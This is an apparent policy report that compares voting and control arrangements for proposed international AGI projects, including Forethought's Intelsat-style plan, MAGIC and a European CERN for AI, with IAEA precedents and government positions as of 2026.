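On 12 June 2025 the IAEA Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations, mainly because it had not explained nuclear material and activities at undeclared sites. Nineteen members voted in favour and three voted against: Russia, China and Burkina Faso. Eleven abstained and two did not vote. Russia and China could not block the finding, though either could have vetoed a Security Council resolution.

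The resolution would have passed even if the Board had counted abstentions as votes against. Its 19 votes in favor were 86% of the 22 votes cast and a narrow majority of all 35 seats. It would have failed only under a stricter rule, such as two-thirds of the whole Board, which would have required 24 votes.

### Where the veto returns

If a state commits a breach, the IAEA Board can demand that the state correct it, withdraw technical assistance and report the matter to the Security Council. The Board cannot impose general sanctions or authorise force. Those powers belong to the Security Council, where any permanent member can veto their use.

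In June 2011 the IAEA Board voted 17 to 6, with 11 abstentions, to report Syria to the Security Council over a suspected secret reactor. Russia and China voted against, and the Council took no action. In 2006, by contrast, Russia and China supported the Board's decision to report Iran and then allowed the Council to impose sanctions.

The nuclear deal that Iran reached with six powers in 2015 got around the veto by changing the default outcome. Security Council Resolution 2231 lifted the earlier sanctions but allowed a party to the deal to complain of a serious breach. The sanctions would then return after thirty days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. A permanent member could veto the continuation of sanctions relief but could not use its veto to stop the sanctions from returning.

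France, Germany and the United Kingdom used this procedure in August 2025. On 19 September a resolution to continue the relief received only four of the nine votes it needed, and the sanctions returned later that month. Russia and China disputed the legality of the process, so the rule formally restored the sanctions without ensuring that every state would enforce them. An AGI treaty could use the same design for access to the project's models, suspending it after a reported breach unless the board voted otherwise.

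### Judging members and owning an asset

The IAEA mainly inspects facilities that states own, to judge whether they have kept their promises. A joint AGI project would own, or at least control, the model itself, so its members would have more to lose in a vote. Russia and China lost no money, technology or access to a shared facility when the IAEA Board found against Iran. If an AGI project's board voted to deploy a model over a founder's objection, that founder would have helped pay for a system it considered dangerous or that its rivals could use. States may therefore accept a simple majority for inspection findings but not for decisions about a shared model.

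Ownership also makes some decisions easier to enforce. The IAEA must ask others to act against Iran, but a project that controlled its own computers could stop a run or cut off a member's access without going to the Security Council. It could not stop a secret national programme outside its data centres. An AGI treaty that covered both the project and national programmes could let a simple majority of the board judge breaches and require broader support to release weights or deploy a model.

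Reserved seats would also require a definition of "most advanced in AI". The IAEA's phrase covers both technology and raw materials, and an AI version would need to specify which kinds of strength count. A test based on the best models would favour states where the leading companies are based, even if those governments did not control the companies. A test based on computing power would favour states that host large data centres, including foreign-owned ones. Counting the production of advanced chips and chipmaking machines would bring in states that have no leading model but could slow other states' progress.

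A project would have to measure whichever quality it chose. Public benchmarks would miss models that companies kept for internal use, and a state might exaggerate its abilities to gain a seat or hide them to avoid scrutiny. Inspectors could count chips more easily than rank secret models, although a chip count would not show how well a country used them. The ranking would also need frequent updates, because a state could gain or lose a lead between annual reviews.

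The IAEA leaves the judgement to its outgoing Board, so the decision is partly political. In 1977, because of opposition to apartheid, the Board gave Africa's reserved seat to Egypt instead of South Africa, whose nuclear industry was more advanced. Changing the number of seats has also been difficult. In 1999 the General Conference approved enlarging the Board to 43 seats, but by 2025 too few states had ratified the change for it to take effect.

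An AGI project could instead put a formula for assigning reserved seats in its treaty. Independent technical staff would apply it each year, and the board could overturn the result only by a large majority. The founders would still have to negotiate the formula, and each would know which version gave it a seat. Mistakes would matter less if a reserved seat carried one vote, as at the IAEA, rather than a veto, which a state could use to keep its seat after falling behind.

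## How AGI project proposals divide control among founding states

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis's *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), an early proposal for a joint AGI project, has no voting rule. It proposes an institution that would be the only one in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Member countries would ban other training runs above a set amount of computing power, initially 10²⁴ operations, and restrict exports of advanced chips. The work would take place in one highly secure facility, perhaps in a neutral country such as Singapore. The United States and China might champion the project with a first group of supporters, and every other country could join.

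Hausenloy and colleagues set aside political feasibility and do not say who would govern MAGIC, their proposed consortium. But several of their safety measures require someone to make a decision. Staff would need a way to abort training if a model showed dangerous capabilities, and MAGIC would stop building if it could not prove its models safe. Stopping is a cautious default, but it protects members only if they trust whoever judges the proof. Losing a vote would also matter more under a monopoly, because each member would have given up the right to build its own advanced AI.

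### Forethought's "Intelsat for AGI"

*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (Forethought, 2026) contains the most specific plan for dividing votes. Forethought presents the plan as a work in progress, does not intend to develop it further, and expects many details to be wrong. The plan borrows from Intelsat, where the United States began with a majority of the votes.

There would be nine founding members. Five belong to the Five Eyes intelligence-sharing alliance: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The other four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, are important to the supply of advanced chips. Members would pay for the project in return for equity, and votes would follow equity:

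| Holder | Share of equity |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The other eight founders together | 15% |
| All states in good standing | 10% |
| For sale to other states, companies and individuals | 23% |

A state would be in good standing if it had neither attacked members nor trained very large models without permission. The 10% reserve would go to these states, half in equal shares and half in proportion to population. Companies could buy equity and receive profits but could not vote.

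Most decisions would need a simple majority of the votes. Major decisions, including the values a model follows, its deployment and the release of its weights, would need a double majority of two-thirds of the votes and two-thirds of the founders.

Forethought does not work out what these numbers imply, so the following calculations are this report's. With 52% of the votes, the United States could decide every ordinary matter alone. It could also block every major decision, because everyone else together would have at most 48%. To pass a major decision, it would need the support of five other founders, since two-thirds of nine is six. Any four founders could block a major decision, so either the four chip-supplying states or the four Five Eyes members other than the United States could do so.

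States outside the founding group would have much less power. Even if they bought all the equity for sale and could vote the whole reserve, they would have 33% of the votes, slightly too few to stop the nine founders from reaching two-thirds.

### What the draft treaty leaves out

Forethought also provides a draft treaty in plain English. Its voting clause omits the founders' count, so major decisions need only two-thirds of the votes. The omission may be an oversight, but it would remove the main limit on American power.

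The effect depends on which equity carries votes. The draft ties votes to equity, which suggests that states holding the 10% reserve would vote. But it also lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership, and many of those states would not be members. The table gives the American share in each case.

| Equity that votes | US share of votes | Can the US pass a major decision alone under the draft? |
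|---|---|---|
| Founders only (67%) | 52/67 = 77.6% | Yes |
| Founders and the reserve (77%) | 52/77 = 67.5% | Yes |
| Founders and all equity for sale, if states buy it (90%) | 52/90 = 57.8% | No |
| All equity (100%) | 52% | No |

The United States would have at least two-thirds of the votes as long as no more than 78% of the equity carried votes. If the reserve carried votes, the United States would fall below two-thirds once other states had bought more than 1% of the equity. If the reserve did not, the threshold would be 11%. Sales to companies would make no difference. Forethought's plan is to sell this equity in stages, so the United States might be able to pass major decisions alone during the project's early years. Those decisions include treaty amendments, so it could use that time to change the voting rules.

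The founders' count therefore matters more than the two-thirds threshold. If only founders vote, the count means that a winning coalition needs the United States and at least five of the other eight founders. Of the 512 possible coalitions, 56 + 28 + 8 + 1 = 93 win, so the power to act (the share of coalitions that win) is 18%. The Banzhaf index is 24.9% for the United States and 9.4% for each other founder. Without the count, it is 100% for the United States and zero for the others.

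The draft adds the choice of company to build AGI, the exclusion of members and the enforcement of the treaty to the list of major decisions, but not the start or end of a training run. A run would have to follow a safety policy approved by two-thirds of the votes. Within that policy, the United States could start a run that all eight partners opposed, or refuse to halt one.

Members would also need the project's approval to train their own models with more than 10²⁷ operations, and that approval is not on the list of major matters either. The United States could apparently use its majority to approve an American training run outside the project, although it would have to accept checks that the model could not do much to automate AI research. The draft does not say who decides whether a matter is major. If a simple majority decided, the United States could keep disputed matters off the list.

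### Kill switches and split weights

Forethought recognises that the United States might ignore the rules and take over once the project had built AGI. Its plan therefore gives the other founders some physical control. Half the computing power would be on American territory and half in other founding states. The leaders of all nine founders would have access to kill switches for the data centres. The project would also encrypt the model's weights and divide them among the founders, so that nobody could decrypt them unless two-thirds of the founders agreed.

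Forethought suggests using Shamir's secret sharing to divide control of the model weights among the founders. Engineers would encrypt the weights with a secret key, then choose a random polynomial *f* of degree five with *f(0)* equal to the key. Each founder would receive one point on the curve. Any six founders could combine their points to determine the polynomial and recover the key, but five could learn nothing about the key because their points would fit every possible value.

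This arrangement does not match the plan's voting rule, which lets the United States veto a release of the weights, because any six of the nine founders could recover the key, with or without the United States. The engineers could fix this by splitting the key in two, giving one half to the United States and sharing the other among the remaining eight founders so that any five of them could recover it.

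Encryption would protect stored weights better than weights in use. A model has to be decrypted to run, unless the chips can keep the weights hidden from whoever operates them. The weights also change constantly during training. A host government that controlled the building might be able to copy them before its partners noticed.

The kill switches have a similar weakness, because a host could disconnect them before seizing the site. If any one leader could use a switch alone, the switches could also give each founder more power than its vote does. New Zealand, for example, could stop a run that it could not block by voting. If several leaders had to act together, a host would have more time to respond. Forethought concedes that the United States might refuse shared switches and offers a milder version in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy only its own.

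Keeping half the computing power abroad would slow a government that seized the project, but might not stop it. If the United States had a copy of the weights, it could continue the project in its own data centres. The other founders could do the same in theirs if they also had a copy, so the arrangement might produce two rival projects.

A host country may be able to cut off its partners' access without seizing the project. In June 2026 Anthropic, an American AI company, shut off all users' access to two of its leading models after a US export-control decision. Aerdts (2026), a Dutch state secretary, confirmed in answer to parliamentary questions that European users had lost access because of a domestic American decision that Europeans had no say in and could not appeal. Forethought's proposed project would hire one or more companies to develop AGI, and the companies it gives as examples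 are all American or American-owned. Unless the treaty exempted the project from such orders, the US government could restrict its partners' access without a vote.

### European plans for a "CERN for AI"

*Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) avoids the problem of a dominant member by leaving out the United States. The paper, written for the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, proposes an institution to develop trustworthy general-purpose AI. The institution's founders would be EU states, other members of the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Canada.

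Each country would have one representative on a governing board, and the European Commission might have a seat to break ties. Votes could be "partly weighted" by investment, with a weighted supermajority required for major decisions. The board would appoint the executive director and approve decisions to share models or greatly increase their scale, but would have no role in daily operations. Two boards of independent experts would advise it, and companies would have an advisory role but no control.

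Petropoulos and colleagues leave the voting weights and thresholds for the founders to negotiate. The choice would greatly affect the biggest funders' share of the votes. In a project with 33 members, a state that paid 20% of the cost would have 3% of the votes under equal voting, 20% under fully weighted voting, and about 11.5% if half the votes were divided equally and half followed investment.

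They also suggest a double majority for strategic decisions such as expansion, requiring a supermajority of all full members and another of the founders. At first every full member would be a founder, so the separate founders' vote would add nothing. As new members joined, it would let the founders resist changes to the institution's purpose.

Later members could join at two levels. Full members would pay more, vote and access the most sensitive models, while partial members would work only on less sensitive research and products. The board could suspend the votes of a member that broke the rules, or expel it for a serious breach such as sharing technology without permission. Petropoulos and colleagues contrast this with the United Nations, where they regard Russia's veto as an obstacle.

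The proposed legal form is a Joint Undertaking, a public-private research body set up under Article 187 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. It could accept money from governments and companies, and it would be quicker to create than an organisation based on a new treaty. EuroHPC, the EU's joint supercomputing body, began work ten months after it was proposed. But EU law would govern the institution. Although the non-EU founders (Britain, Switzerland and Canada) would have votes on the board, the EU could change that law, including the rules that created the institution, without their consent.

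Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher who gave feedback on the European plan, has sketched a broader CERN for AI in which many countries and companies would pool their resources in a single civilian project. Companies that supplied much of the computing power and staff would probably ask for some control. The European plan would give them an advisory role and Forethought's would give them a share of the profits, but neither would give them votes. A company with a strong programme of its own might refuse both arrangements.

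### Shares instead of state votes

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has proposed "open global investment", in which one or more corporations would build AGI and people and institutions around the world could buy shares. Governments would set rules for responsible development, and the companies would adopt stronger corporate governance. Safeguards would also protect foreign shareholders against a government taking the company or its profits.

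This could be quicker than negotiating a treaty because the companies already exist, which is a considerable advantage if AGI is close. A country left out of a founding group could still buy a stake, and so could its pension funds and citizens.

But shares would give most governments little control over particular decisions. Shareholders usually elect directors and do not vote on whether to start a training run or deploy a model. Some companies also issue shares with few votes or none, so a foreign government could own a large stake and have almost no influence. Poor countries could afford few shares, and no founders' count would protect them. The home government would keep its power to regulate the company. Open global investment would therefore share profits better than it shares decisions, unless separate agreements between governments limit what the home government can do.

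### Whether the leading state needs a majority

Forethought proposes giving the United States 52% mainly because the US would probably refuse a smaller share. Forethought thinks the likely alternative is American dominance through a national project or private companies, so even limited influence would be an improvement for other countries. An American majority would also allow quick decisions. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) describes the core idea as giving other countries meaningful influence over a small number of decisions while the United States runs the project from day to day.

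The case against letting one state run the project's daily work is that that state could end up controlling everything else. Forethought wants to prevent any single country from controlling superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. But a state that decided when to train, what to train and whom to employ could present its partners with a finished model and leave them little time to object.

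If major decisions require two-thirds of the votes, the United States could veto them with 34%. The extra 18 percentage points, which bring its share to 52%, would give it control over ordinary decisions. Its partners could bargain over that control separately from the veto. They might accept American control of procurement and staffing but ask for a wider vote on large training runs.

Those partners have more leverage than their 15% suggests. The Dutch company ASML is the only one that makes the machines needed to print the most advanced chips. Forethought suggests that the smaller founders form a coalition before talking to the United States, and that they could threaten to withhold chips or chipmaking equipment. These threats would be more believable if governments thought AGI was close. Carrying them out would also hurt the smaller founders themselves, and the United States could retaliate.

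A project without the United States could divide its votes more evenly, but it might not build the leading model. Petropoulos and colleagues estimate that their European institution would cost €30–35 billion over three years. Forethought expects the largest single training run to cost about $1 trillion by the end of the decade. If that is even roughly right, the European founders would control a model well behind the American one.

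### Whether China is a founder

Hausenloy and colleagues name China as a possible champion of MAGIC because a ban on outside development works only if the states able to break it take part. Forethought leaves China out of the founding group because it assumes the United States would not accept China's inclusion. Forethought also prefers a coalition of democracies, which it expects to be less likely to support a dictatorship and more willing to compromise. China could join later, and Forethought leaves Taiwan out partly to make that easier.

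China has little apparent reason to accept those terms. It would need the project's permission to train frontier models. In return, it could buy some of the 23% of equity for sale, but that stake could not block a decision that all nine founders supported. Forethought acknowledges that a project without China could lead to a race or conflict.

If China were a founder, more governments would have access to secret work, and the United States and China might each demand a veto. The two countries could instead keep their development projects separate and negotiate an agreement on limits and inspections. Each would give up some freedom without sharing its models.

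### Whether founders' rights should expire

Forethought's proposed treaty would be temporary, with permanent arrangements required within five years of the development of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. Forethought argues elsewhere in its series that the first AGI project could become a de facto world government if progress were fast enough. A small group of founders would have a weak claim to hold that kind of power permanently.

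Petropoulos and colleagues would give the founders a lasting role because they worry that new members could weaken the institution's purpose. But they would have its governance reviewed as AI advances. A plan agreed beforehand would set out which new checks to add when models reach certain capabilities.

The original rules may expire too late to help. If the project built AGI in 2030, they could last until 2035, and the founders would meanwhile be making decisions about far more powerful systems. The start of the five-year period could also be disputed. Forethought defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than human experts, and would leave doubtful cases to an expert committee, but the draft does not specify who would appoint the committee.

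The draft also doesn't specify what would happen if the members missed the deadline. If the old rules continued, the United States would benefit from delay, as it did at Intelsat. To give the United States a reason to negotiate on time, the treaty could set replacement rules in advance, such as a 40% cap on any member's votes, that would apply automatically if talks failed.

### Government positions in late 2026

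Governments have started to discuss international oversight of AI, but the texts they have issued contain little about voting. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) lists leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission. A day later, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) put the number of countries at 21. The signatories ask UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

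The proposed institution would oversee AI rather than build it, and the call does not allocate votes. Four of the nine founding states in Forethought's proposal signed at the launch: Australia, Canada, Germany and the Netherlands. The United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea and New Zealand did not. China, France and India did not sign either. Stanciuc reports that the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, hoped to broker a global AI agreement during the United Kingdom's upcoming G20 presidency.

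France joined Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain in a further declaration on 9 November, along with companies including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. The *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026) commits them to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to publishing non-sensitive findings. National authorities would still set or recognise safety standards and oversee compliance.

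China has gone further in creating an institution. In July, 29 countries signed an agreement to found the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) lists Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Laos and Kazakhstan among the founding members. It describes the organisation's aims as making AI beneficial, safe and fair, but gives no voting rule and mentions no plan to build AGI together. Kazakhstan also signed the September call, so at least one government is willing to join both efforts.
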